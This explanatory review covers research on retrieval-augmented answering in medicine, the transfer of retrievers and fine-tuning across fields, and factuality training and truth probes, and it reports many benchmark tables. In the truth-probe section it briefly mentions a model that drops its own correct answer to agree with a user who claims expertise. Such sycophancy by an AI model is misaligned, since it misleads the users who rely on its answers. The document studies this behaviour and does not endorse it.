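Li and Zhu also had GPT-4 compare pairs of long answers to consumer health questions and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's rating for usefulness from 932 to 1,271 but lowered readability from 1,180 to 1,082. Li and Zhu write that retrieval also improved medical knowledge, but in their table that rating falls from 1,062 to 696, with a similar fall for GPT-3.5. If the table is right, GPT-4 judged the answers more useful but less sound, and in medicine that loss would outweigh the gain.

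### Medical and general retrievers

If specialist sources help, a specialist retriever might be expected to help too. MedCPT, which learned from 255 million clicks in PubMed searches, had no clear advantage in either study. Li and Zhu compared it with BGE-base, a general retriever of about the same size, using GPT-3.5 to write the answers. The third test asks how a drug, gene or disease relates to another:

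| Retriever | PubMedQA | MedQA | Drug and disease links |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base (general) | 68.7% | 67.3% | 35.4% |
| MedCPT (medical) | 67.9% | 65.8% | 34.4% |
| BM25 (shared words) | 61.3% | 62.1% | 31.2% |

MedCPT trailed BGE-base by at most 1.5 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. A much larger general retriever did no better than BGE-base. BM25 scored clearly lower, though it often does well in fields the trained retrievers have not seen.

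Kim and colleagues replaced MedCPT with a general retriever built on a Qwen language model and found no consistent difference. With either retriever, the improved pipeline raised both Llama models' scores on every type of question. They point out that the facts distinguishing one diagnosis from another may not resemble the description of the patient, and that training on PubMed searches doesn't solve this problem.

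In *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025) also found that none of MedCPT, BM25 and the general retriever Contriever was consistently best across 11 datasets and five models. On MedMCQA, a set of exam questions, all three retrievers lowered the scores of four of the models. But the retrievers searched only the dataset's own training examples, so the models were given other exam questions rather than medical evidence.

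These results support the general-skill view for the retriever, since one with no special medical training did as well as one trained on medical searches. They also suggest that a better retriever may not improve answers much by itself. When Ren replaced a small general retriever with a stronger one, the precision of the top three passages for the Kenyan cases rose from 0.270 to 0.396. The share of key facts in the answers barely changed, from 0.125 to 0.126, and was higher, at 0.178, with no retrieval.

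### Knowledge the model doesn't already have

Kim and colleagues argue that retrieval should matter most for new guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and patients' records, which benchmarks rarely cover. They do not conclude that strong models can do without it. They tested only systems that search once for every question. They did not test systems that decide when to search or search repeatedly, or commercial products such as OpenEvidence.

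Some studies come closer to these conditions. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) uses 512 questions on which medical knowledge has changed. Adding just the abstract of the first PubMed result to the prompt raised the F1 scores of five models by 3.2 to 16.2 points. GPT-4o gained 8.7 points, far more than it did on the exam sets in either study above. This supports the Yale team's argument, but GPT-4o still scored only 39.8 out of 100 with the abstract.

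A test on imaging guidelines gave a similar result. *Bridging Clinical Narratives and ACR Appropriateness Guidelines* (2025) describes a system that recommends scans according to the American College of Radiology's criteria. With retrieval, its first choice exactly matched the guideline in more than four out of five cases. Without retrieval, performance dropped sharply for every model, and GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.486. Small models with the guideline often beat larger ones without it. As in the mouth cancer trial, however, the answers counted as correct came from the same guideline that the system searched.

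*MDIA* (2026) attributes 62.8% of the cases where a system of several AI agents scored zero on HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical tasks, to gaps in the system's knowledge. One gap was a 2017 update on using antibiotics to prevent heart infection. The developers project that guideline retrieval would add 3 to 5 points.

Even a perfect search would not solve the whole problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. For each change, they gave the models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, without a search, and asked them to write the updated recommendation.

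GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model tested, recognised 98.0% of the changes, and 91.6% of its recommendations were clinically correct. But it carried over only 77.9% of the changes in full, with every clinically important detail, such as the dose, the threshold or the patients concerned. Qwen3-4B, the smallest Qwen model tested, recognised 90.8% of the changes and carried over 58.5% in full, and 80.2% of its recommendations were clinically correct. Larger models wrote better recommendations, but they still recognised more changes than they fully applied.

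Some of the missing details matter to patients. Two physicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers and judged that 144 had not fully incorporated the change and that 61 of those were clinically incorrect. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated advice from 5.9% to 4.3%, but had no clear effect on how many changes it applied in full. This is another reason to remove superseded guidelines from a corpus.

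Zeng and colleagues also ran Qwen3-4B without the new text, but they judged clinical correctness only for answers written with it. Their results therefore measure how well models use the right passage, but not how much it improves their answers. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5 to extract and check the guideline changes and to do most of the grading, so its mistakes could have affected every stage. Ren's corpus included Tanzanian and Zanzibari standards, but the test questions came from elsewhere and did not depend on them.

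None of these studies combines a current strong model, information it could not have learned and a full comparison with and without retrieval. A decisive test would use questions whose answers changed after the model's training data ended, or appear only in a hospital's protocols or records. The model would answer each question three times: alone, with ordinary retrieval from a corpus of old and new documents, and with the right passage supplied by hand. Clinicians who didn't know how each answer was produced would mark false statements, missing facts and missed urgent diagnoses.

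Suppose the model answered 60% of questions correctly alone, 65% with ordinary retrieval and 90% with the right passage. The right passage would add 30 points, but ordinary retrieval would add only 5, so the developers should work on the search. If the model scored 65% even with the right passage, a better search would barely improve its accuracy.

The test would need about 625 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, if retrieval turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong on a fifth of them. It should also include questions whose answers have not changed, because a hospital's doctors will ask those too, and the Yale results suggest that retrieval is most likely to make a strong model worse on them.

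## Whether training to use documents works in new fields

A good search helps little if the model ignores the results. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o cited fewer than half of the relevant passages in its prompt. Developers can try to correct this by training a model on many questions, each with retrieved passages and a good answer. If the general-skill view is right, training on one subject should also help with others.

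Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues tested this idea in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025). Their questions covered biomedicine, finance, technical support, university courses, film plots and everyday subjects such as cooking. They count 13 domains, one for each question set, although two come from successive years of the same biomedical contest. The models they trained, such as Llama-3-8B, are small and now old, so the direction of the changes is more informative than the scores.

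### Uneven gains before any training

The researchers first ran the models with no special training. SPLADE-v3, a retriever that matches words but has also learned which related words to add, searched each collection. A second model re-ranked the results, and the answering model received the top five passages. Another language model, SOLAR-10.7B, compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it 1, 0.5 or 0. Llama-3-8B's average marks were:

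| Questions | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research (BioASQ) | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| COVID-19 papers (CovidQA) | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Trivia, using web results (SearchQA) | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Film plots (ParaphraseRC) | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| IBM technical support (TechQA) | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Finance (FiQA) | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| University course syllabuses (SyllabusQA) | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The fall on syllabuses is surprising, because a model can hardly know how many credits a course carries without reading its syllabus. Retrieval seems to have caused much of the fall. Most syllabuses have a passage on grading, for example, so the retriever can easily return one from the wrong course. With BM25 as the retriever, Llama-3-8B scored 0.56, or 0.61 with re-ranking. The questions name a course by a code such as "UMASS-Math3312023", and BM25 gives rare words extra weight, which probably led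 it to the right syllabus.

Misrahi and colleagues write that stronger retrievers brought systematic gains in all domains, but they base this claim on four other question sets. BM25 did worse than SPLADE-v3 on all four. The syllabus figures appear only in their appendix.

The choice of judge also affected the result. When Llama-3.1-70B marked the syllabus answers, the scores were 0.30 without retrieval and 0.31 with it. The reference answer to one sample question is "No/insufficient information", and a model without documents might well give the same answer. Judges that score such replies differently could produce different results on whether retrieval helped.

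### Retrievers outside the field they were trained for

The syllabus result fits an older finding about search. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021), in *BEIR*, assembled 18 datasets from fields including biomedicine, finance, news and science. They ran ten search systems on them, most of which had learned from MS MARCO's web-search questions. Their measure, nDCG@10, rewards a system for placing relevant documents near the top of its first ten results. When a question has just one relevant document, the formula reduces to:

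score = 1 ÷ log₂(rank + 1)

The document earns 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and nothing below tenth.

TAS-B, a retriever trained on web searches, scored 0.408 on web search, while BM25 scored only 0.228. On BioASQ, BM25 did better, scoring 0.465 to TAS-B's 0.383. Across the 18 datasets, TAS-B averaged 2.8% below BM25, and another trained retriever, DPR, averaged 47.7% below it. A high score in the training field was therefore a poor guide to performance elsewhere. Re-ranking transferred better. A re-ranker also trained on web searches improved BM25's results by 11% on average and helped on 16 of the 18 datasets.

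The comparison somewhat favoured BM25, because the makers of several datasets had used word matching to choose which documents people would judge, and unjudged documents counted as irrelevant. When Thakur and colleagues judged 980 previously unjudged question-document pairs for a set of COVID-19 searches, BM25's score rose from 0.656 to 0.668, while that of a trained retriever called ANCE rose from 0.654 to 0.735. BioASQ's makers had also used word matching, so part of BM25's lead there may come from the same bias.

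Thakur and colleagues also tried adapting TAS-B to each collection. They used a language model to write questions for the collection's documents, then trained TAS-B on the question-document pairs. Its score rose from 0.481 to 0.619 on the COVID-19 searches but only from 0.300 to 0.308 on finance. On general questions about Wikipedia, it fell from 0.463 to 0.358.

Newer retrievers have mostly overtaken BM25. Velev and Spitz (2026), in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, ran 33 retrievers on the 14 publicly available BEIR datasets. BM25 averaged 0.427, and 24 of the other 32 did better. SPLADE-v3 scored 0.508, and the best, NV-Embed-v2, scored 0.612.

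Some of this progress may come from retrievers having trained on the benchmark's own fields. *Influence Guided Sampling for Domain Adaptation of Text Retrievers* (2026) lists about 304,000 training judgements from six BEIR datasets, including ones on finance and medicine, as well as those from MS MARCO. Velev and Spitz used a version of the retriever RetroMAE that had trained on BEIR data, so its score of 0.469 does not cleanly measure performance in unfamiliar fields.

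The choice of test fields can also make a retriever look better than it is. *Hypencoder Revisited* (2026) re-ran a retriever whose developers had reported good results on five BEIR datasets. The retriever again beat TAS-B on all five, but on only three of eight other datasets. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) found that retrievers tuned for questions requiring complex reasoning often did less well on other kinds of search.

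### RAFT and training for a single collection

Training the model that writes the answers began with the narrower aim of doing well on a document collection that the developers already had (*RAFT*, Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024). *RAFT* compares this to studying for an open-book exam with the same book that the student will use on the day.

Each training example in RAFT contains a question, one or more passages that answer it, and several distractors, which are passages that don't. In one example, the question is where the hotel company linked to the Oberoi family has its head office. One passage connects the family to the Oberoi Group, and another places the group's head office in Delhi. GPT-4 writes a reference answer that quotes both passages, explains how they fit together and ends with "Delhi". The model is then trained to produce that whole answer from the question and passages.

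For some questions, the developers remove the useful passages and leave only distractors, so the model has to memorise the answer. The best share of questions to keep with their useful passages ranged from 40% to 100% across datasets.

Zhang and colleagues compared RAFT with ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers, using Llama-2-7B. The last three tests ask for working code that calls a software library:

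| Test | Untrained, with passages | Fine-tuned, no passages | Fine-tuned, with passages | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 58.8 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 0.03 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 35.3 |
| Hugging Face | 26.4 | 61.1 | 42.6 | 74.0 |
| Torch Hub | 8.6 | 84.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 43.1 | 86.6 | 60.3 | 86.9 |

RAFT scored highest on every test, but better reading of the passages doesn't explain all of its gains. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, a fine-tuned model given no passages did almost exactly as well, so most of the improvement there must have come from learning the field's answers or their format. Zhang and colleagues attribute the untrained model's poor scores to an answering style that didn't match the reference answers. Learning that style helps on tests from the same field, but reference answers in another field may use a different style.

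The RAFT paper covers only testing on the same set of documents used in training, and later work has kept that aim. Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, vary how relevant the passages are and train on several wordings of each answer. They report that their models' answers contain up to 10% more of the reference answers' words, in relative terms, than those of existing methods. Their baselines included a version of RAFT with its share of corrupted examples tuned for the task. They also mix general questions into the training so that the model forgets less of what it knew.

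### Training on general questions

Misrahi and colleagues tested models in fields other than the one they were trained on, which RAFT had not done. They combined ten public question sets into about 450,000 general-knowledge questions and retrieved five passages for each from Wikipedia and MS MARCO. They trained the models to produce the reference answer, which was usually a few words. For the hotel question, it would be just "Delhi".

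They used LoRA, a method that leaves the model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W, the corrected version is:

W′ = W + B × A

B and A are two narrow tables with far fewer numbers than W. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers trained about 42 million numbers, roughly half a percent of the model's size.

Training raised scores on questions like those it used. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 0.65 to 0.71 on general knowledge and from 0.75 to 0.82 on web-search trivia. On biomedical questions it barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.70. On six question sets that require long answers, covering finance, lifestyle, recreation, science, technology and writing, it fell from 0.61 to 0.49. The other two models' scores on long answers also fell by at least 0.10.

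Adding distractors, as RAFT does, did not solve this. Training Llama-3.2-1B with random passages in place of the lowest-ranked ones lowered its average from 0.50 to 0.49. The model got better at handling random passages at test time, but not reliably better at handling other changes, such as receiving 20 passages instead of five.

### Two remedies

The first remedy limits which weights can change. When a language model reads a prompt, each of its attention layers turns every word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process one word, the layer compares that word's query with the keys of the words before it and its own:

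attention to word j = exp(q · kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ sum of the same expression over all those words

Here q is the current word's query, kⱼ is the key of word j, and d is the length of each list. The layer then adds up the values, weighted by these attention scores. Queries and keys therefore determine which words the model uses, and the values and later layers determine how it uses them. Misrahi and colleagues trained only the weights that produce queries and keys, hoping that the model would learn which parts of a passage to use without learning to answer in a few words.

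The second remedy, distillation, changes the answers used for training. It has three steps:

1. The retriever finds five passages for each training question, as before.
2. A teacher model, Mistral-7B, reads the question and passages and writes a full answer, usually with some explanation.
3. The student model trains to reproduce the teacher's answer from the same question and passages, and never sees the short reference answer.

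Llama-3-8B's results with retrieval were:

| Questions | Untrained | Short answers | Short answers, queries and keys only | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Biomedical | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Web-search trivia | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Films, syllabuses and technical support | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Long answers | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
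| Average of all sets | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Restricting the training to queries and keys recovered 0.09 of the 0.12 lost on long answers. Training on the teacher's answers recovered all of the loss and added another 0.06, and the choice of which weights to train then made little difference. Llama-3.2-1B gained even more from distillation: its average rose from 0.51 to 0.60.

Mistral-7B averaged 0.64 without training, slightly less than the student, Llama-3-8B, after distillation. On web-search trivia, Mistral-7B scored 0.72 and the student scored 0.80, so the student did not simply copy the skill of a better model.

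However, training did not make up for a bad search. On syllabus questions, training on the teacher's answers raised Llama-3-8B's score from 0.26 to 0.37, still below the 0.40 it scored with no documents. Switching the retriever to BM25 raised the untrained model's score to 0.56.

Distillation doesn't always protect a model's other abilities either. *RAFT* (2026), a paper on a fine-tuning method unrelated to the earlier RAFT, compares several ways to train three small models for a specialist field. In one field, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on a test of following instructions by 2.2 to 5.7 points, and SDFT, an existing distillation method, lowered them by 1.0 to 7.4 points. The paper's own method, which combines distillation with cleaner data, raised all three scores slightly.

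### Did short answers cause the loss?

Misrahi and colleagues think that short reference answers taught the models a style that didn't suit other fields. If so, the damage should depend on how long an answer the new field expects, whatever its subject. Their results for individual question sets allow a check. These are Llama-3-8B's scores before and after training on short answers:

| Question set | Reference answers | Before | After |
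|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research | Short | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Web-search trivia | Short | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Film plots | Short | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Course syllabuses | Short | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| COVID-19 papers | Mixed | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Technical support | Long | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Finance | Long | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Other five long-answer sets (average) | Long | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Scores rose on every set with short answers and fell on every set with long answers. The syllabus and technical-support questions give the clearest comparison, because both depend on documents the model is unlikely to know. The researchers put them in the same group, where a gain on one hid a loss on the other. Results for Llama-3.2-1B also split by answer length.

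The models wrote much less after training on short answers. On the long-answer sets, the share of the reference answers' words that Llama-3-8B's answers contained fell from 34% or 42% (the paper's tables disagree) to 7%. The judge still gave these answers an average of 0.49, which suggests that it was lenient about missing detail. The loss in completeness was probably greater than the fall in scores implies.

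This supports the explanation, but length is only one difference between the two kinds of training answer. The teacher wrote its answers from the retrieved passages, while the short answers came with the question sets. When the search missed the evidence, a short answer trained the model to state something its passages didn't support. The teacher's answers were more likely to match the passages, and they also showed how to get from the passages to a conclusion, much as RAFT's answers do. Researchers could separate these effects by shortening the teacher's answers to a few words and training on those.

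One result doesn't fit the style explanation well. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B passages that contained the answers to the BioASQ questions, which removes most of the effect of search. The untrained model scored 0.78, and ordinary training on short answers lowered this to 0.75, even though BioASQ's reference answers are short. Training only queries and keys gave 0.79, and training on the teacher's answers gave 0.81. This suggests that ordinary training may also have made the model slightly worse at reading. The differences are small, though, and the same training had raised the BioASQ score when the model used ordinary search.

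The researchers also split the answers into claims and checked each against the passages. A larger share of Llama-3.2-1B's claims were supported after distillation from the teacher, but part of that gain comes from style, because the untrained model often restated the question and the checker counted each restatement as an unsupported claim. The untrained model's answers had 96 claims containing "question" or "ask", compared with 15 after distillation.

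### From one specialist field to another

All of these models were trained on general knowledge and tested in specialist fields. Few experiments appear to train a model in one specialist field and test it in another. In 2025, Misrahi and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had trained models for retrieval and tested them in a new field. RAFT and the method by Bhushan and colleagues train and test models within one field. In *SimRAG*, Xu, Liu and colleagues also adapt a model to the field where it will be used, such as science or medicine, because they expect a general system to struggle there.

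Distillation raised Llama-3-8B's biomedical average by 0.03, but Misrahi and colleagues did not train the same model on biomedical questions for comparison, so the transfer ratio is unknown even for training on general questions.

The distillation results give the general-skill view some support, since training on Wikipedia and web pages improved answers about finance, COVID-19 and technical support. Finance is the closest of these to a tax office's work. On finance questions, Llama-3-8B scored 0.55 with no documents, 0.51 with retrieval, 0.43 after training on short answers and 0.61 after training on the teacher's answers. The best version scored only 0.06 higher than the original model without documents. The finance questions also mix fact with opinion, so they are closer to a discussion of personal finance than to a query about a filing deadline.

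## Whether training for factual accuracy carries over to new subjects

A model that has learned to use documents still has to answer many questions without any. To make those answers more accurate, a developer might fine-tune the model on true statements. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that this can have the opposite effect when the statements are new to the model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

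### How true facts can lead to false answers

The researchers first tested which factual questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer. For each question, such as "Where is Benedict located?", they collected 170 answers, varying the examples in the prompt. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model several times on correct answers, changing the share of unknown facts each time, and tested it on other questions. A right answer on the test therefore had to come from the model's original training.

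The model learned unknown facts slowly, and they did little harm if training stopped early. When the training set held only unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at the early stopping point to 25.8% once the model had learned them all. Over the same period, accuracy on facts the model had reliably known before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known share − 8.3 × unknown share

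The two shares are the fractions of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned. Gekhman and colleagues also tested seven kinds of question that were absent from the training set, and for these the three numbers were 36.2, 3.2 and −3.0. Learning a set made up entirely of unknown facts lowered accuracy by 8.3 points on the same kinds of question and by 3.0 points on new kinds, so a little over a third of the drop carried over.

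Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training a model on facts it does not know also teaches it to give answers for which it has no basis, including on other subjects. Training on the locations of towns could therefore produce false answers about who founded a company. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that newly learned answers also become more likely in unrelated contexts. A model that had just learned that Benedict is in Hubbard County might then name Hubbard County when asked about other places.

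If the first explanation is right, the same questions could be used to train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact. The researchers took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and changed the answers for those facts to "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After the original training, it answered every question and got 43.0% right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right and 22 wrong with the changed answers, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong with the original ones. These experiments used a single model and answers of a few words.

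### Wikipedia text against the model's own

In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) studied longer answers and other subjects. They fine-tuned three small and now old models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B) to write biographies, summaries of book and film plots, and explanations of medical terms.

The researchers compared training on text from Wikipedia with training on the model's own writing, which consisted of ten answers for each prompt. Software split each text into single claims, and the researchers compared two ways of removing the bad ones. One used a program that checked each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article. The other used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states (the numbers it computes while processing text), to predict whether each claim was true. The researchers trained each probe on claims that the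 checking program had already labelled, about people, plots or terms used nowhere else in the experiment.

Another model joined the surviving claims into a paragraph. If none survived, the training answer became an apology for not knowing the subject. The researchers kept the number of claims equal across the methods, and they added a control that chose which claims to keep at random. Mistral-7B's factuality on new items from the same subject was:

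| Training text | Filter | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Wikipedia | None needed | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Model's own | Random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model's own | Wikipedia check | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model's own | Probe | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

The best training text was the set of biographies that the probe had filtered. These produced a more accurate model than Wikipedia's own text did, even though Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of their claims. Newman and colleagues think this is because Wikipedia contains many facts the model doesn't know, which would encourage guessing, as in the earlier experiments. Consistent with this, using the probe to remove claims from Wikipedia text raised factuality on biographies by 12 points, although the removed claims were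 presumably true.

The probe also favoured vague claims. For the German geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, it accepted "Raumer published books", while only the Wikipedia check accepted a claim naming one of his major works. Claims that only the probe accepted were shorter on average for every model and subject. A model trained on vague claims will probably write vague claims, which are more often true, and this advantage remains even when the number of claims is equal.

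Even the random filter produced about half of the improvement on biographies. It may have taught the model more than brevity, because the number of claims it kept was taken from the other methods. So its training answers would still have been short, or just an apology, for people about whom the model had written little that was true.

On short trivia questions, training on the correct answers lowered Mistral's accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%. Training instead on the model's own filtered answers raised it to 72.9% with the Wikipedia check and 71.0% with the probe, but the model then declined about a fifth of the questions.

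### What carried over between subjects

The researchers next tested Mistral and Llama-2 on subjects that were not in their fine-tuning data. The scores below are for models trained on their own writing, which the probe had first filtered. The table also gives the transfer ratio for each pair of subjects.

| Tested on | Trained on | Mistral-7B | Ratio | Llama-2-7B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
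| Biographies | Plots | 29.6% → 68.6% | 0.83 | 31.6% → 55.2% | 0.69 |
| Biographies | Medical terms | 29.6% → 56.8% | 0.58 | 31.6% → 49.2% | 0.51 |
| Plots | Biographies | 13.6% → 59.7% | 0.80 | 47.4% → 53.2% | 0.49 |
| Plots | Medical terms | 13.6% → 54.1% | 0.71 | 47.4% → 46.4% | −0.08 |
| Medical terms | Biographies | 34.6% → 53.6% | 0.56 | 33.2% → 49.2% | 0.50 |
| Medical terms | Plots | 34.6% → 52.0% | 0.51 | 33.2% → 45.2% | 0.38 |

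Training on biographies raised Mistral's score on biographies by 47.0 points, from 29.6% to 76.6%. Training on plots raised the biography score by 39.0 points, a ratio of 0.83. Most of the other ratios are around a half or higher, which supports the general-skill view more strongly than most of the evidence so far.

The exception is Llama-2 tested on plots after medical training. Its score fell by one point, well within the variation between runs, and it fell to 38.2% when the Wikipedia check replaced the probe. Llama-2 already did fairly well on plots, so it had less to gain. The medical training set was also the smallest, with 500 terms compared with 7,207 biographies.

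These tests had no random filter, so it is unclear how much of the transfer came from the models writing less. It may be a large share, because randomly filtered biographies had raised Mistral's score to 53.4%, and medical training raised it to only 56.8%.

The three subjects are also more alike than their names suggest, because all the reference documents came from Wikipedia and every prompt asked for a description of one named thing. None of the tests required the model to apply a rule to someone's circumstances, as it would have to when asked whether a taxpayer can deduct a home office.

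### The cost in true statements

Factuality is a percentage, so a model can improve it by saying less. The number of true claims that a user gets is roughly:

true claims per prompt = factuality × claims per answer × share of prompts answered

For Mistral's biographies after training on plots, this is 0.686 × 13.7 × 0.555, or about 5. The same calculation gives the other figures here:

| Training | Claims per answer | Prompts declined | True claims per prompt | False claims per prompt |
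|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1 | 1.2% | 18 | 44 |
| Biographies | 10.5 | 29.3% | 6 | 2 |
| Plots | 13.7 | 44.5% | 5 | 2 |
| Medical terms | 9.3 | 3.1% | 5 | 4 |

Training on plots removed about 42 false claims and 13 true ones per prompt. That might suit someone who would otherwise repeat the errors, but a researcher who checks every claim anyway would lose most of the useful leads. The experiment doesn't show how many of the lost claims a good biography needs, so the loss in completeness could be larger or smaller than these counts suggest.

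The table also helps explain why training on plots seemed to transfer better than training on medical terms. The model trained on plots declined almost half the biography prompts, probably including many of the hardest, while the one trained on medical terms answered nearly all of them. Both gave about five true claims per prompt, but the model trained on medical terms gave more false ones.

Some of the remaining claims contain very little information. Two people rated 100 biographies by the Mistral model trained on biographies, giving 0 for nothing useful, 1 for a vague answer and 2 for a detailed one. The average was 0.95. The only claim in one biography that scored 0 was that Kurt Eberhard "came to prominence".

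Greater accuracy did not always make answers less informative. When Mistral was trained on biographies and tested on plots, its answers still contained about 10 claims, but factuality rose from 13.6% to 59.7%, so true claims per prompt rose from about 1.4 to 5.8. However, the starting score looks oddly low compared with Llama-2's 47.4%, and a problem with Mistral's answers before training might explain part of the rise.

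All these scores treat a claim as false if the Wikipedia article doesn't support it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scored other models' biographies against web searches and against the person's Wikipedia article alone. With Wikipedia alone, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. Untrained Mistral's long biographies may therefore have contained more than 18 true claims each, in which case training removed more true claims than the table shows.

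Developers could let users choose how to balance accuracy against detail. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes training a model to meet a factuality level stated in the prompt. Mistral-7B did not reliably follow such requests before training, but afterwards its answers became more factual as the requested level rose. A pharmacist could then ask for only the most certain facts about a drug, while a student could accept a higher risk of error to get more detail.

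### One signal of truth or several

Newman and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect transfer. If a model's internal states contain one general signal of whether a claim is true, training the model's answers to follow that signal in one subject might also improve accuracy in others. Other researchers have looked for such a signal by training a probe on one kind of question and testing it on another. They usually report the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

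Probes work well on the questions they were trained on. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, read the internal states at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On trivia questions, their probe for a version of Mistral-7B had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best of several untrained methods based on the model's output probabilities.

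They then tried each probe on the other nine of their ten datasets. Most scores were above 0.5, but the probes rarely did better than the output probabilities, so they may have been detecting little more than the model's ordinary confidence, not a general signal of truth. The clearest exceptions were between tasks that need similar skills, such as three sets of factual questions, or tests of common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truth, each tied to a skill.

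*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. Its researchers suspected that earlier probes failed to transfer because they were trained on too few kinds of data. They trained probes on many datasets at once and found evidence of a representation of truth shared across tasks.

Most later studies have found narrower signals. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes trained on different tasks relied on largely different features of the internal states, and combining several probes did not produce one that transferred reliably. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested classifiers that use individual neurons, the small computing units inside a model. Across five models and six domains, their AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 in a new one. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026),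 Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found that the signal appears in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks, and that the instructions in the prompt can change it.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tried to reconcile the two sides using Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than most in this dispute. Their probes transferred well among definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed (AUC of about 0.55) when the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all these kinds of data together did well on every one. A probe's failure to transfer from one kind to another therefore doesn't prove that no general signal exists, since the probe may have missed it.

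But the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of data it was tested on, so its success doesn't show that it would work in a new field. The general signal also seems to have little influence on what the model writes. When the researchers altered the internal states along signals specific to one domain, the model became more confident in correct answers, but altering them along the general signal made performance slightly worse.

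Accuracy training may carry over to new subjects even if no single part of a model's internal states tracks truth in all of them. Newman and colleagues compared trained models in their cross-subject tests, and had finished using each subject's probe before that training began. Models trained on text filtered by Wikipedia transferred nearly as well as those trained with the probe. For example, Mistral scored 67.9% on biographies after training on plots with the Wikipedia check, and 68.6% with the probe. A model could learn to leave out obscure details and decline requests about unfamiliar names in any of these subjects, with or without a shared internal signal of truth. Orgad and colleagues would expect some transfer here anyway, because all three subjects mainly test factual recall.

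### Training on answers that software can check

Checking claims one by one is slow and expensive. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks* (2023), Jones, Palangi and colleagues proposed training on an artificial task where a computer can detect every made-up answer. In one version, the prompt contains a list of random names and asks for several that start with a particular letter. Any name the model gives that isn't on the list is made up. They wanted a task that models often fail, so that there would be something to learn, and hoped the improvement would carry over to real work.

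The name task trains faithfulness rather than factuality, because the right answer is always in the prompt. A model that learned it perfectly might invent less when summarising a medical record but still get a geologist's date of birth wrong when answering from memory.

A model's memory can also be checked automatically, using questions with short, known answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used such questions for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. They removed test questions that asked for any fact in the training set, so the model could not improve its test score just by memorising answers.

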